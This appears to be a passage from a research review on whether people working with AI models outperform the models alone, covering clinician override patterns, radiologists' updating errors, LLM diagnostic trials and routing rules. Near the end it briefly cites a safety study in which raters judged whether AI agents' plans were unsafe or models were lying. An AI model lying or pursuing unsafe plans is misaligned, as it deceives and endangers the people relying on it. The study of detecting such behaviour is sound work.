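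| Shown with the answer | Agreed with right answers | Agreed with wrong answers | Accuracy, Theta 50% right | Accuracy, Theta 90% right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% | 62.7% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% | 72.1% |
| Links to sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% | 69.2% |
| Both | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% | 74.2% |

Explanations made people more likely to agree with both right and wrong answers. Sources increased agreement with right answers and reduced agreement with wrong ones, which an explanation would also have to do to help people tell them apart. The difference between the two effects of sources was statistically significant, although the increase for right answers was not significant by itself. People given sources scored slightly above Theta, but Theta was right only 50 percent of the time, no better than chance. If Theta were right 90 percent of the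 time, getting people to agree with it would matter more than helping them spot its errors. People given only explanations would then score higher than people given only sources, though every group would still score at least 15 points below Theta.

Sources make an answer checkable in Fok and Weld's sense if people open them. In this experiment, 189 of the 308 participants never did. When Theta was wrong, people who clicked on a source were right 37.0 percent of the time, compared with 24.2 percent for people who had sources but did not click. More careful people may have clicked more often, so the links may not account for the whole difference.

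Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. In one, more than two thirds of South Americans were said to live in Brazil, but the population figures given were 213 million out of 430 million, or about half. People agreed with the wrong answer 69.7 percent of the time when its explanation was inconsistent and 83.3 percent of the time when it was consistent, a significant difference. People can catch a contradiction without solving the problem, but most still accepted the answer. With only three such questions, their topics may partly explain the result.

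Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, made checking easier by putting the evidence one click away on the same screen. They asked 208 people to judge eight claims from fact-checking websites, each shown with a language model's verdict and two documents. People could use the verdict or decide that the claim needed more research. One group saw reasons for the verdict, another saw reasons for the model's uncertainty, and a third saw only the verdict and a certainty score.

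People used 73.4 percent of the correct verdicts and 35.7 percent of the wrong ones. The kind of explanation made no significant difference to either figure. Explanations reduced checking without making people measurably better or worse at spotting wrong verdicts. Of those without an explanation, 83 percent opened all the evidence, compared with 55 to 57 percent of those with one. Warren and colleagues credit the easy access to evidence for people's success, but every group had that access, so the experiment did not measure how much it contributed. People could also decide that a claim needed more research, which left it unanswered, so these figures cannot show whether people with the model would have been more accurate than the model alone.

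## Clinicians with diagnostic models: counting the overrides

People working with a model can lose points by rejecting good advice or by accepting bad advice, and a team's accuracy score does not show which happened. Campagner and colleagues analyzed seven studies with enough detail to tell the two apart. In each study, clinicians gave a diagnosis on their own, saw a model's diagnosis and then gave a final one. In four studies, the clinicians' final answers were less accurate than the model alone. In the other three, they were more accurate than both the model and the clinicians' first answers.

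### Eight patterns of right and wrong

Each of the three answers can be right or wrong, which makes eight patterns. Campagner and colleagues write each pattern as three digits, for the first answer, the model's answer and the final answer in that order, with 1 for right and 0 for wrong. The table lists the patterns with their counts from one of the seven studies, in which radiologists judged knee MRI scans.

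| Pattern | What the clinician did | Knee MRI decisions |
|---|---|---|
| 111 | Kept a right answer that the model shared | 947 |
| 101 | Kept a right answer against wrong advice | 202 |
| 100 | Gave up a right answer for wrong advice | 21 |
| 011 | Gave up a wrong answer for right advice | 46 |
| 010 | Kept a wrong answer against right advice | 238 |
| 000 | Kept a wrong answer that the model shared | 82 |
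| 110 | Gave up a right answer that the model shared | 11 |
| 001 | Gave up a wrong answer that the model shared | 1 |

The last two patterns are odd, because the clinician and the model agreed and the clinician then chose the opposite answer.

### Why most overrides have to be right

Suppose that the model is more accurate than the clinician and that the clinician never overturns an answer they share. Patterns 110 and 001 then never occur. If each code stands for that pattern's share of all cases, the three accuracies are:

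- clinician alone = 111 + 101 + 100
- model alone = 111 + 011 + 010
- team = 111 + 101 + 011

The team's accuracy minus the model's is 101 − 010, the difference between right and wrong overrides. The team therefore beats the model exactly when Human Correction holds. Because the model is more accurate than the clinician, a team that beats the model also beats the clinician, so Human Correction is necessary and sufficient for beating both.

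If the clinician is more accurate than the model, the harder task for the team is to beat the clinician. The team's accuracy minus the clinician's is 011 − 100, the switches that corrected an error minus the switches that introduced one. The team therefore does better than the clinician only if more than half of the clinician's switches to the model's answer are right. Campagner and colleagues call this condition Algorithmic Correction.

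The proof also has a version for clinicians who sometimes overturn an answer they share with the model. The harm from these overrides is 110 − 001, the correct shared answers they overturn minus the wrong ones they fix. The team outscores both the clinician alone and the model alone exactly when 101 − 010 and 011 − 100 are each larger than that harm.

### Knee scans: two thirds of the errors fixed, and still a loss

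In the MRI study, radiologists kept their own answer against the model's advice in 440 decisions and were right in 202 of them, or 46 percent. They also dropped an answer that they and the model had agreed on 12 times, which corrected one mistake and introduced 11. In total, they corrected 203 of the model's 306 errors but replaced 249 of its 1,242 correct answers with wrong ones. Across all 1,548 decisions, they were right 46 fewer times than the model alone, or 77 percent of the time compared with 80 percent.

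The radiologists fixed two thirds of the model's errors mostly by keeping their first answers. They disagreed with the model in 507 decisions and switched to its answer in only 67. Their first answer was right in 44 percent of the disagreements, so if they had never switched, 44 percent of their overrides would have been right. The actual figure was barely better, at 46 percent.

When the radiologists began with a wrong answer and the model had the right one, they switched to the model's answer in 46 of 284 cases, or 16 percent. To beat the model, they would have had to switch in 47 more of those cases, or 33 percent in total, without changing any other decision.

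### Four studies below the model, three above it

The table gives the results for all seven studies, calculated from the published counts. The last column covers overrides in which the clinician kept a first answer that differed from the model's.

| Study | Clinicians alone | Model alone | Team | Overrides that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bleeding in colonoscopy videos | 73.0% | 83.5% | 77.9% | 410 of 1,059 (39%) |
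| Heart traces (ECG) | 59.3% | 70.0% | 66.4% | 71 of 173 (41%) |
| Knee MRI | 76.3% | 80.2% | 77.3% | 202 of 440 (46%) |
| Inflammation in the small bowel | 77.7% | 80.8% | 80.3% | 336 of 686 (49%) |
| Ulcerative colitis | 82.6% | 80.0% | 84.2% | 494 of 839 (59%) |
| Colorectal lesions | 76.9% | 72.9% | 80.2% | 954 of 1,205 (79%) |
| Spinal X-rays | 78.8% | 77.8% | 88.2% | 45 of 54 (83%) |

The results fit the theorem. Human Correction failed in the four studies where the team scored below the model and held in the three where it beat both partners. Algorithmic Correction held in all seven, so clinicians gained something from the advice in every study. The theorem is arithmetic and would hold in any data that met its assumptions, so the fit is not independent evidence for it. The studies do show how often clinicians meet the condition.

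The model was more accurate than unaided clinicians in all four studies where clinicians using it scored below the model alone, and less accurate in all three where they scored above it. So none of the seven studies is an example of clinicians improving on a model that was more accurate than they were.

The spinal X-ray study has the largest gain, 9 points over the clinicians alone and 10 over the model alone. The orthopedists changed an answer they shared with the model 26 times, and 16 of those changes were for the worse, but their other overrides and switches were right so often that this had little effect on the result. But the study used only 12 images. The model was wrong in 22 percent of the decisions, or about three images, and a different three might have been much harder to correct.

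### The dominance trap

Campagner and colleagues interpret the four shortfalls as a "dominance trap". They argue that a model that clearly outperforms its users can erode their willingness or ability to correct it, which keeps the team from beating the model alone. They warn that users who rely too heavily on such a model have fewer chances to catch its mistakes.

If this were happening, clinicians should abandon right answers to follow wrong advice more often when the model has a larger lead. The eight patterns make it possible to check this.

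| Study | Model's lead over clinicians (points) | Switched to right advice | Switched to wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart traces (ECG) | 10.7 | 71 of 173 (41%) | 12 of 83 (14%) |
| Bleeding in colonoscopy videos | 10.5 | 376 of 1,025 (37%) | 75 of 485 (15%) |
| Knee MRI | 3.9 | 46 of 284 (16%) | 21 of 223 (9%) |
| Inflammation in the small bowel | 3.1 | 184 of 534 (34%) | 61 of 397 (15%) |
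| Spinal X-rays | −1.0 | 38 of 47 (81%) | 5 of 50 (10%) |
| Ulcerative colitis | −2.7 | 174 of 519 (34%) | 141 of 635 (22%) |
| Colorectal lesions | −3.9 | 827 of 1,078 (77%) | 540 of 1,494 (36%) |

(The ECG study has 71 of 173 in both tables by coincidence.)

In the four studies where the model outscored the clinicians, the team scored below the model mainly because clinicians trusted it too little. In all four, clinicians rejected most of the right advice they received when their own first answer was wrong. They gave up a right answer for wrong advice between 9 and 15 percent of the time. The two highest rates of that error, 22 and 36 percent, come from studies in which the clinicians outscored the model and the team beat both.

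A simpler explanation for the shortfalls is that a more accurate model is right in most disagreements, so clinicians with the same habits are wrong more often when they override it. In the bleeding and colitis studies, both part of a single project involving 274 medical professionals, clinicians accepted correct advice at similar rates, 37 and 34 percent respectively. But their first answer was right in only 32 percent of disagreements about bleeding, compared with 55 percent of those about colitis. If the clinicians in the bleeding study had switched at the same rates as those in the colitis study, about 36 percent of their overrides would have been right, and they would still have scored below the model.

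The model's accuracy alone does not show whether the team fell short or succeeded. It was between 80 and 81 percent for knee MRI, small-bowel inflammation and colitis. The team fell short on the first two but succeeded on colitis, where the clinicians were more accurate to begin with.

Campagner and colleagues say they did not design the analysis as a controlled experimental validation, and the seven studies differ in specialty, difficulty and participants as well as in the model's lead. Researchers simulated the model in five of the studies, including all four that showed a shortfall, so they chose how often the advice would be wrong. Only the colorectal and spinal studies used real systems. A direct test would give similar clinicians the same cases with models of different accuracy.

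The samples were not representative either. *Five Degrees of Separation* (Cabitza, Campagner and colleagues) describes several of these studies as laboratory work on past cases, with participants recruited through personal and professional contacts. A short experiment that makes clinicians commit to an answer first may also miss a trap that could develop over months of daily use.

### The same model with the advice shown first

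Two of the shortfalls come from experiments that also varied how clinicians received the advice but kept the model's accuracy the same. In *Rams, Hounds and White Boxes* (Cabitza, Campagner and colleagues, 2023), some clinicians answered before seeing the advice, as in the counts above, and others saw the advice together with the case. The study also tested the effect of adding an explanation.

In the ECG experiment, the simulated model was right 70 percent of the time. Readers who answered before seeing its advice ended up between 63 and 69 percent, depending on their experience and whether they saw an explanation. Readers who saw the advice first scored 82 or 83 percent. The researchers assigned readers to the two orders at random, and the difference was highly significant.

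In the knee experiment, the model was right 80 percent of the time, and the radiologists' final accuracy ranged from 73 to 86 percent. The lowest score came from less specialized radiologists who answered first and then saw the advice with a colored map of the image regions it was based on. The highest came from more specialized radiologists who saw the advice and the map at the start. Showing the advice first gave significantly better results overall, but with only 12 radiologists, no two individual conditions differed significantly.

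With a 70 percent accurate model, one group of cardiologists scored below the model and another scored 12 points above it, so the model's accuracy cannot explain why the first group fell short. Cabitza and colleagues suggest that people who have committed to an answer defend it, which fits the low switching rates in the counts.

The size of the ECG gain is hard to explain. Among the readers who answered first, both the reader and the model were wrong in 169 of 840 decisions. Even someone who always chose correctly between the two answers would have reached only 80 percent. Readers who saw the advice first did better than that, so either they found some correct answers that neither a reader working alone nor the model would have given, or they were better readers to begin with. The study used only 20 traces, and the advice on the first five was always right, which may have affected how much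 people trusted it.

The published figures for the knee study are also inconsistent. The 2023 scores for radiologists who answered first average about 81 percent, slightly above the model, while the 2026 counts give 77 percent. Twelve radiologists reading 120 scans each would have made 1,440 decisions, but the counts include 1,548, and *Five Degrees of Separation* mentions 14 radiologists. The two analyses probably used different sets of records. The finding that radiologists seldom switched is more certain than the finding that they scored below the model, because the 2023 paper also concluded that they relied too little on the advice.

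### Colorectal lesions and the model's "uncertain" answers

The colorectal study is the largest of the seven and used a commercial system. Reverberi, Rigon and colleagues (2022), in *Experimental evidence of effective human–AI collaboration in medical decision-making*, asked 21 endoscopists to judge whether 504 lesions in colonoscopy videos were adenomas, which can become cancerous. The endoscopists viewed the videos first without the system's diagnosis and then, at least two weeks later, with it. They were right 76.8 percent of the time without it and 80.2 percent with it.

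The long gap between viewings may explain why the endoscopists appear to have overturned 418 shared answers. An endoscopist who watches a difficult video twice may give different answers, whether or not they receive advice.

Whether the team beat the model depends on how the model is scored. Its diagnosis could change from frame to frame, so the endoscopists reported how they read its overall diagnosis. In 1,498 of 10,584 viewings, they found the output uncertain or did not notice it. Campagner and colleagues used an accuracy of 73 percent, which counts all of these viewings as errors by the model. Excluding them, the model was right 84.9 percent of the time. When an algorithm, rather than the endoscopists, interpreted the output, the model was right 79.3 percent of the time with uncertain outputs counted as errors and 84.5 percent with them excluded.

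More than half of the model's "errors" in the counts were therefore cases where it gave the endoscopist no clear advice. Many of the 954 right overrides may be right answers that the endoscopists reached on their own. It would be fairer to compare the team with a rule that copies the model whenever it gives a diagnosis and otherwise uses the endoscopist's answer. This rule would match the team's 80.2 percent if the endoscopists were right on about 52 percent of the uncertain cases, and would beat it if they did better. Reverberi and colleagues do not report how often the endoscopists were right on those cases, but 52 percent is well below the 77 percent they scored overall.

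The endoscopists did show skill in choosing when to follow the system's advice. Correct advice multiplied their odds of a correct diagnosis by about 3.5, while wrong advice divided those odds by only about 1.9. They seem to have judged the system's reliability by how steady its output was. When they rated its confidence as very high, it was right 91 percent of the time, and they switched to its diagnosis in 89 percent of disagreements. When they rated its confidence as very low, it was right 67 percent of the time, and they switched in 28 percent of disagreements. As with the beer reviews, a usable signal of the model's confidence may have helped more than an explanation of its answer would have.

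### Radiologists, chest X-rays and the patient's history

The radiologists in the knee study gave the model too little weight, but right and wrong answers alone can't show how they combined its advice with their own reading. To study how radiologists do this, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment, reported in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*. They asked 227 professional radiologists to read chest X-rays from 324 past patients at Stanford, estimate the probability of each abnormality and decide whether to follow up.

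Every radiologist saw the X-ray. The researchers varied independently whether the radiologist also saw the model's probabilities and whether the radiologist saw the patient's clinical history, such as laboratory results and the referring doctor's notes. The model was CheXpert, a neural network trained on 224,316 chest X-rays without any of that history. The history could therefore give radiologists relevant information that the model lacked, like the broken leg in Meehl's example.

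Most participants read each patient once, in one of the four conditions. The researchers also had 33 radiologists read every patient in all four conditions, with at least two weeks between readings, to see how advice changed the same radiologist's view of the same patient. Another 35 read each patient first without the model and then with it.

Many chest abnormalities have no definitive test, so Agarwal and colleagues used the averaged opinion of five experienced chest specialists as the right answer. This is closer to the emulating mode than the discovering mode, since people define the right answer. The specialists saw the clinical history and the model did not, which put the model at a disadvantage. The main results held under several other definitions of the right answer.

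The model scored an AUC of 0.85, better than 78 percent of the radiologists. A statistical formula that combined each radiologist's unaided probability estimate with the model's reached 0.88, so the radiologists' estimates contained information that the model's lacked. Seeing the patient's history brought the radiologists' estimates 4 percent closer to the specialists' verdict. Seeing the model's predictions moved their estimates 18 percent closer to the model's but, on average, no closer to the verdict. Most of the radiologists would have matched the specialists better by copying the model's predictions.

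The average combines benefits and harms. Advice helped when the model predicted with high confidence that an abnormality was absent, and did harm when its prediction was uncertain. It also helped radiologists who were unsure of their own reading and harmed those who were confident that nothing was there. About 48 percent of radiologists did better with the model. Bonuses for accuracy made no significant difference, and only 16 percent of participants said in a survey that they thought the model was inaccurate.

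### Too little weight, and evidence counted twice

An ideal reasoner cannot expect to do worse with more information, so the harm from uncertain predictions means that the radiologists were making a mistake. Agarwal and colleagues identify two mistakes by comparing the radiologists with someone who follows Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence. The rule is simplest in terms of odds, which are the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false. Each new piece of evidence multiplies the odds, so on a logarithmic scale it adds to them. The researchers estimated how much weight radiologists gave to each part:

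- log-odds with advice = 0.88 × own log-odds + 0.26 × evidence from the model

Someone who follows Bayes' rule gives a weight of 1 to both their own reading and the model's. The radiologists gave nearly full weight to their own reading and about a quarter of the proper weight to the model's, which Agarwal and colleagues call automation neglect. If a radiologist puts the chance of an abnormality at 20 percent and the model supplies independent evidence that should multiply the odds by eight, the correct answer is 67 percent, but the estimated weights give 34 percent.

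The harm comes from the second mistake, which Agarwal and colleagues call signal dependence neglect. The radiologist and the model look at the same X-ray, so the model's prediction partly reflects what the radiologist has already taken into account, but the radiologists updated as if it were separate evidence. The first mistake, giving good advice too little weight, wastes some of the advice's value but does not explain the harm. A radiologist who makes only that mistake still adjusts in the right direction, and changes a decision only when a perfect reasoner would change it too.

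This can push someone the wrong way. Suppose, as an invented example, that 10 percent of patients have an abnormality and the model gives one patient a 30 percent chance, which on its own is a reason for concern. The radiologist has already seen a suspicious shadow and put the chance at 50 percent, and the model usually gives about 60 percent to images with such a shadow. The prediction of 30 percent is then reassuring, and the radiologist should lower the estimate. A radiologist who treats the prediction as separate evidence compares it with the 10 percent base rate and raises the estimate instead, to about 59 percent with the weights above.

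The radiologists' answers show this error. When the model gave a probability between 20 and 60 percent, they raised their own estimates on average, although under Bayes' rule they should have lowered them. A behavioral model that included both this error and automation neglect fitted the data much better than one with automation neglect alone, and only the combined model reproduced the harm from uncertain predictions. The advice made radiologists less accurate on the roughly 23 percent of readings where treating the prediction as separate evidence would push the estimate in the wrong direction. It made them more accurate on the 25 percent where they moved in the right direction but not too far, and slightly less accurate on the rest. The three effects nearly cancel.

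This is further evidence against a dominance trap in which people defer too much to a strong model. The radiologists gave too little weight to a model that outperformed most of them. But trusting the model more would not fully fix the problem, because a radiologist who gave it full weight and still counted shared evidence twice would end up further from the right answer when the model's advice was misleading. A later section covers the mathematics of shared information.

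### Dividing the cases instead of sharing them

Agarwal and colleagues used their results to work out who should read which X-rays. For each prediction by the model, they compared the model alone, a radiologist alone and a radiologist with the model, counting both the cost of wrong decisions and about $10 per patient for the radiologist's time. When the model was confident that an abnormality was absent, radiologists did better with its prediction than without it, but the model alone did better still. When the model was uncertain, radiologists did better without seeing its prediction.

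The best policy therefore rarely has a radiologist and the model work on the same case. For airspace opacity, a cloudy area in the lungs, radiologists would handle about half of the cases if missing an opacity were harmful enough, and the model would handle the rest. The radiologists would mostly work without seeing the model's prediction. If they combined the evidence correctly, the best policy would show them the model's predictions in many more cases, so training could change this conclusion. Agarwal and colleagues did not test training to correct the two mistakes.

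In *Five Degrees of Separation*, Cabitza and colleagues examine a different arrangement, in which no clinician sees the model's advice. If the first clinician and the model disagree, a second clinician reads the case without knowing about the disagreement, and the majority decides. With *H* for the clinicians' accuracy, *A* for the model's and independent errors, the expected accuracy is:

- accuracy = *H* × *A* + (1 − *H*) × *A* × *H* + *H* × (1 − *A*) × *H*

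The first term is the chance that the clinician and the model are both right. The other two are the chances that they disagree and the second clinician sides with whichever is right. With 76 percent for the clinicians and 80 percent for the model, the formula gives 87 percent, the same figure Cabitza and colleagues report for the knee scans. Errors are seldom fully independent, since a scan that misleads one radiologist may well mislead another. The arrangement also takes more work, because about a third of the scans in the knee study would have needed a second reading.

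## People with large language models, 2024 to 2026

Clinicians using narrow diagnostic models scored below the model alone in the studies where the model was more accurate than they were. Physicians using large language models have also scored below the model alone in most trials, even though the test cases did not come from a random split. Two studies from 2026 found that always choosing the better of the human and model answers would add 9 to 13 percentage points, but neither people nor automatic rules achieved much of that gain.

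### Training data without a known boundary

A classifier for hotel reviews or defendants learns from one dataset, so researchers know which cases the dataset contains and what population they came from. A large language model learns from a vast collection of text that its developer rarely publishes. That text may include a test question word for word, a discussion of it, or hundreds of similar cases, so researchers can't easily establish whether the question is in-distribution.

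Some researchers check whether their test cases appear in the model's training text. McDuff, Schaekermann and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Accurate Differential Diagnosis with Large Language Models*, searched for any 512-character stretch of their 302 cases and found matches for 51, none of them from 2022 or 2023.

Others use cases that the model cannot have seen. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) used descriptions of real patients that had never been made public. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) used questions written from skin-disease case reports published after the training cutoff of every model tested. GPT-5 answered 77.1 percent of these correctly, and 92.7 percent of questions from public exam collections. The new questions required a written answer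 and the exam questions were multiple choice, so the difference does not measure memorization.

A case the model has never seen can still be in-distribution, since a new description of gout, for example, may closely resemble thousands of older ones. Checking that cases are unseen can make memorization unlikely, but it cannot show that they come from a different population. However, if people still score below the model on unseen cases, the pattern does not depend on randomly splitting one dataset into training and test cases.

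### The first trials: GPT-4 and AMIE

In late 2023, Goh and colleagues randomly assigned 50 US physicians to work with or without GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time. Both groups could use their normal reference sources. Each physician had an hour for up to six cases and, for each case, listed three possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, a final diagnosis and the next steps. Graders scored the answers without knowing who had written them.

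The median score was 76 percent for participants with GPT-4 and 74 percent for those without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92 percent. The estimated difference between the two groups was 2 points, with a 95 percent interval from −4 to 8, so the trial did not show that using GPT-4 improved participants' scores.

In this trial, "the model alone" meant GPT-4 with a prompt the researchers had refined over several rounds. The physicians wrote their own questions, so they may never have seen answers as good as those behind the model's 92 percent score. In the hotel-review experiment, by contrast, people saw the same answers that counted toward the classifier's score. The 16-point gap in Goh and colleagues' trial could therefore come from physicians rejecting good advice, not getting it, or both. The model's score is based on only 18 responses, three for each case.

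McDuff and colleagues tested AMIE, a medical model built on Google's PaLM 2, in a 2025 *Nature* study. Twenty physicians worked on 302 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, and two physicians read each case. Both first listed up to ten possible diagnoses without help. One then revised their list using web search and other references, while the other used those sources and AMIE. A list counted as correct if it contained the final diagnosis.

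*Towards accurate differential diagnosis with large language models* (McDuff, Schaekermann and colleagues, 2025) compared physicians' lists of possible diagnoses with those of AMIE, a language model. Physicians' lists included the right diagnosis 33.6 percent of the time unaided, 44.5 percent after search and 51.8 percent after using AMIE. AMIE's own lists included it 59.1 percent of the time. Physicians using AMIE added the right diagnosis to 73 lists and dropped it from 11. With search, they added it to 37 and dropped it from 12.

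This scoring method favors teams, because a list of ten has room for both the physician's ideas and the model's. At least half of the lists written with AMIE had two or more unused places. The physicians also saw scans and tables of test results, while AMIE received only text. Even so, physicians working with AMIE scored about 7 points below AMIE alone. AMIE scored about the same when the researchers cut each of its lists to the length of the physician's, so its longer lists do not explain its lead.

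Overlap between the test cases and the model's training data also does not explain why physicians using AMIE scored below AMIE alone. In McDuff and colleagues' published table, they scored 3 points lower on the cases listed as having no overlap and 10 points lower on the rest. The counts of overlapping cases conflict, with 51 in the preprint's text and 249 in the published table.

### Trials from 2025 and 2026

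Later trials changed how physicians received the model's advice, trained them to use it, or used a newer model.

Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, reused Goh and colleagues' cases and scoring with 70 physicians. They replaced open-ended chat with a fixed procedure in which physicians pasted the whole case into a customized GPT-4. Some physicians saw the model's analysis before answering, while others answered first and then received the analysis and a comparison with their own.

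*The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* reports a trial that Ihsan Ayyub Qazi led with 58 physicians in Pakistan. All of them first completed 20 hours of training, which covered how to recognize the model's mistakes. The researchers then gave a randomly chosen half access to GPT-4o.

In *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology* (2026), Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues gave 97 physicians difficult kidney cases. Those in the AI group answered, saw a fixed set of suggestions from GPT-5 and answered again. Chanda and colleagues had 46 dermatology physicians answer multiple-choice questions before and after seeing advice from CORA, a system that finds passages in medical guidelines and textbooks and cites them with its answer.

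The table compares these trials with the first two. The scoring differs between trials, so the scores are comparable only within a row.

| Model and setting | Without the model | With the model | Model alone | Team minus model (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, open-ended chat | 74% | 76% | 92% | −16 |
| AMIE | 33.6% | 51.8% | 59.1% | −7.3 |
| GPT-4, set procedure | 75% | 82% or 85% | 87% or 90% | −2 to −8 |
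| GPT-4o, trained physicians | 42.6% | 71.4% | about 83% | −11.5 |
| GPT-5, kidney cases | 37.2% | 57.5% | 77.1% | −19.6 |
| CORA, skin-disease questions | 70.8% | 82.6% | 87.5% | −4.9 |

All four later trials found a significant benefit from the model, unlike Goh and colleagues. None found that physicians with the model outscored it.

The study by Everett and colleagues, in which physicians followed a set procedure for using the model, comes closest to an exception. Physicians scored 85 percent when they saw the model's analysis first and 82 percent when they answered first. The model alone scored 90 percent according to the abstract and 87 percent according to the results section. The researchers found no significant difference between the model and either group, but they graded only 30 of the model's responses, so they could have missed a real gap of several points. They also found signs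 that the model's supposedly independent analysis followed the physician's first answer when the model could see it.

The smaller gap suggests that many physicians in the earlier trial never obtained GPT-4's best answer. That cannot be the whole explanation, because every physician in the AI group of the kidney trial saw GPT-5's suggestions, and the group still scored almost 20 points below GPT-5 alone. When a physician's first answer was wrong and the suggestion was right, the final answer was still wrong in 93 of 178 responses. Wrong suggestions led physicians to abandon only one of their 69 right first answers. The main problem was that physicians trusted the model too little, as it was for the radiologists reading knee scans.

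Training did not close the gap either. Qazi's physicians had learned to use the model and look for its mistakes, but they still scored 11.5 points below it. According to LUMS, Qazi's university, physicians did better than the model in 31 percent of cases, often because it had missed a warning sign or something about the patient's circumstances. They therefore had knowledge to contribute, but they lost more in the other cases than they gained in these.

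### Right and wrong overrides with CORA

Chanda and colleagues published enough detail to count the overrides. Across 736 decisions, CORA was right 644 times, and the physicians' final answers were wrong in 67 of those. CORA was wrong 92 times, and the physicians' final answers were right in 31 of those. The overrides therefore lost 36 more correct answers than they gained, which is the 4.9-point shortfall in the table.

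The physicians' first answers were right in 48 of the 92 decisions that CORA got wrong. If they had kept those 48 answers and copied CORA in every other decision, they would have been right 94.0 percent of the time. They kept 31 of the 48, a fairly good record. The larger loss came from the 171 decisions in which their first answer was wrong and CORA's was right. They failed to adopt CORA's answer in 61 of those.

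The physicians seem to have used the citations to decide whether to accept CORA's answer. When CORA was right and their own first answer was wrong, they switched in 77 percent of cases if they thought a cited passage supported CORA's answer, and in 34 percent if they did not. When CORA was wrong and they had been right, they kept their answer in 23 of 25 cases if they saw no support in the citations, but in only 8 of 23 if they did. Citations were a useful guide on average, but they failed in the cases where a physician could have improved on the model. Chanda and colleagues did not randomize the quality of the citations, so other features of those cases may have contributed.

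The questions came from public exam collections, so some may have been in the training data for Llama 4 Scout, the model behind CORA's answers. That could have raised the model's score, but it would not explain why physicians rejected correct answers shown on the screen.

### How far the physician trials generalize

All of these trials used written cases that someone had already organized around a diagnosis. A physician with a real patient also has to decide what to ask and which tests to order. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (2026) comes closer to practice. In that study, physicians included the right diagnosis among their top three in an estimated 74.6 percent of consultations with AI and 62.3 percent without it, which is further evidence of augmentation.

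Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, calls Goh and colleagues' study the only randomized trial of open-ended diagnostic reasoning and concludes that AI has not been shown to help with such tasks. Sánchez overlooks the trials by Qazi's team and by Bentegeac and colleagues, which both found large benefits. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, pooled earlier studies and found that clinicians with a model did not consistently outperform the model alone.

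Current models can score much higher than physicians. In *Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models* (2026), graders scored plans for investigating and treating primary-care patients. On a 100-point scale for diagnostic tests and examinations, Anthropic's Opus scored 90.3 and physicians 66.9. For initial treatment, the scores were 86.6 and 61.2.

### Combining answers by confidence

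An automatic rule can collect the person's and the model's answers separately and choose one, which researchers call routing or hybridization. Because the person doesn't see the model's advice, they can't be swayed by it when it is wrong or defend a first guess against it.

In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) tested routing on questions from public test sets covering expert knowledge, facts, long documents and detecting deception. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini answered each question 20 times, and the researchers used its most common answer. Three to five people recruited online also answered each question, and the researchers used the majority answer. The researchers left out one test set on which the model scored 98.3 percent, because people could add almost nothing.

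On the 952 questions used for the final test, people answered 49.9 percent correctly and the model 68.9 percent. The routing rules compared the people's confidence with the model's, after calibration on separate questions. One rule used the people's answer only when their confidence was above one threshold and the model's was below another. The best rules scored 69.3 percent, about four more correct answers than the model alone. The study was far too small to distinguish that gain from chance.

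The most that any rule of this kind could achieve is the score of a perfect chooser, which picks the right answer whenever either side has it:

- perfect chooser's accuracy = model accuracy + share of cases that only people get right

On 8.9 percent of the questions, people were right and the model was wrong, so a rule that always picked the correct answer when either had it would score about 77.8 percent. The best rules tried gained 0.4 of those 8.9 percentage points.

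GPT-5-mini was about as confident in its wrong answers as in its right ones, so its confidence gave the rules little help in deciding when to use its answer. On the deception questions, its confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones no better than chance. Because the model was much more accurate overall, the safest policy was to use its answer on almost every question, and the rules did so on 93 to 99 percent of them.

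The human corrections still followed a pattern. People did well on questions they could answer with a single search, while the model was better at questions that required several linked steps. On one set of deception questions, people noticed attempts at social manipulation and the model noticed technical threats. On another, people spotted warning signs familiar from everyday fraud. A rule based on the type of question might do better than one based on confidence, but Xu and colleagues did not test this.

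### Showing people the model's two best answers

Xu and colleagues also tried helping people directly on the questions where GPT-5-mini was least confident. They showed people its two most likely answers, each with a short explanation. On the 122 test questions of this kind, people were right 28.4 percent of the time without help and 38.3 percent with it, compared with 37.7 percent for the model.

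This meets the definition of complementary performance, but the lead over the model is worth less than one question in 122. The gain over unaided people was also uneven. Accuracy rose by 17.4 points on questions the model got right and by 5.3 points, which was not statistically significant, on questions it got wrong. Weighting each figure by its share of the questions gives the total:

- 0.377 × 17.4 + 0.623 × 5.3 = 9.9 points

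Two thirds of the improvement came from the 38 percent of questions on which copying the model's answer would have been enough to get them right. People tended to fix on the first suggestion and discount the second, even when the second was right. Someone who always picked the better of the model's answer and the majority answer of unaided people would have scored 53.3 percent on the same questions, 15 points above people with the model's help.

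In another condition, the model split each question into smaller ones, and people answered those on which it had low confidence. This helped on questions about long documents but not at all on detecting deception. In a conversation about gardening, for example, people had to check the advice rather than judge whether the AI giving it was behaving suspiciously. They could not correct a mistake that the smaller questions did not cover.

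### Safety-related judgments

GPT-5-mini's 19-point lead left little for people to add. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, October 2026) reported results on tasks where people and models were more evenly matched. Online raters and models judged, for example, whether an AI agent's plan was unsafe or whether a model was lying. The study covered 3,957 questions and used the most common answer among three raters as the human answer.

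People were right on 62.5 percent of the questions and Anthropic's Sonnet on 65.3 percent. A perfect chooser would have scored 78.0 percent. The table compares these results with the two earlier studies for which the same figures can be calculated.

| Questions and model | Only people right | Only the model right | Model alone | Perfect chooser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skin disease, CORA | 6.5% | 23.2% | 87.5% | 94.0% |
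| Mixed test sets, GPT-5-mini | 8.9% | about 28% | 68.9% | 77.8% |
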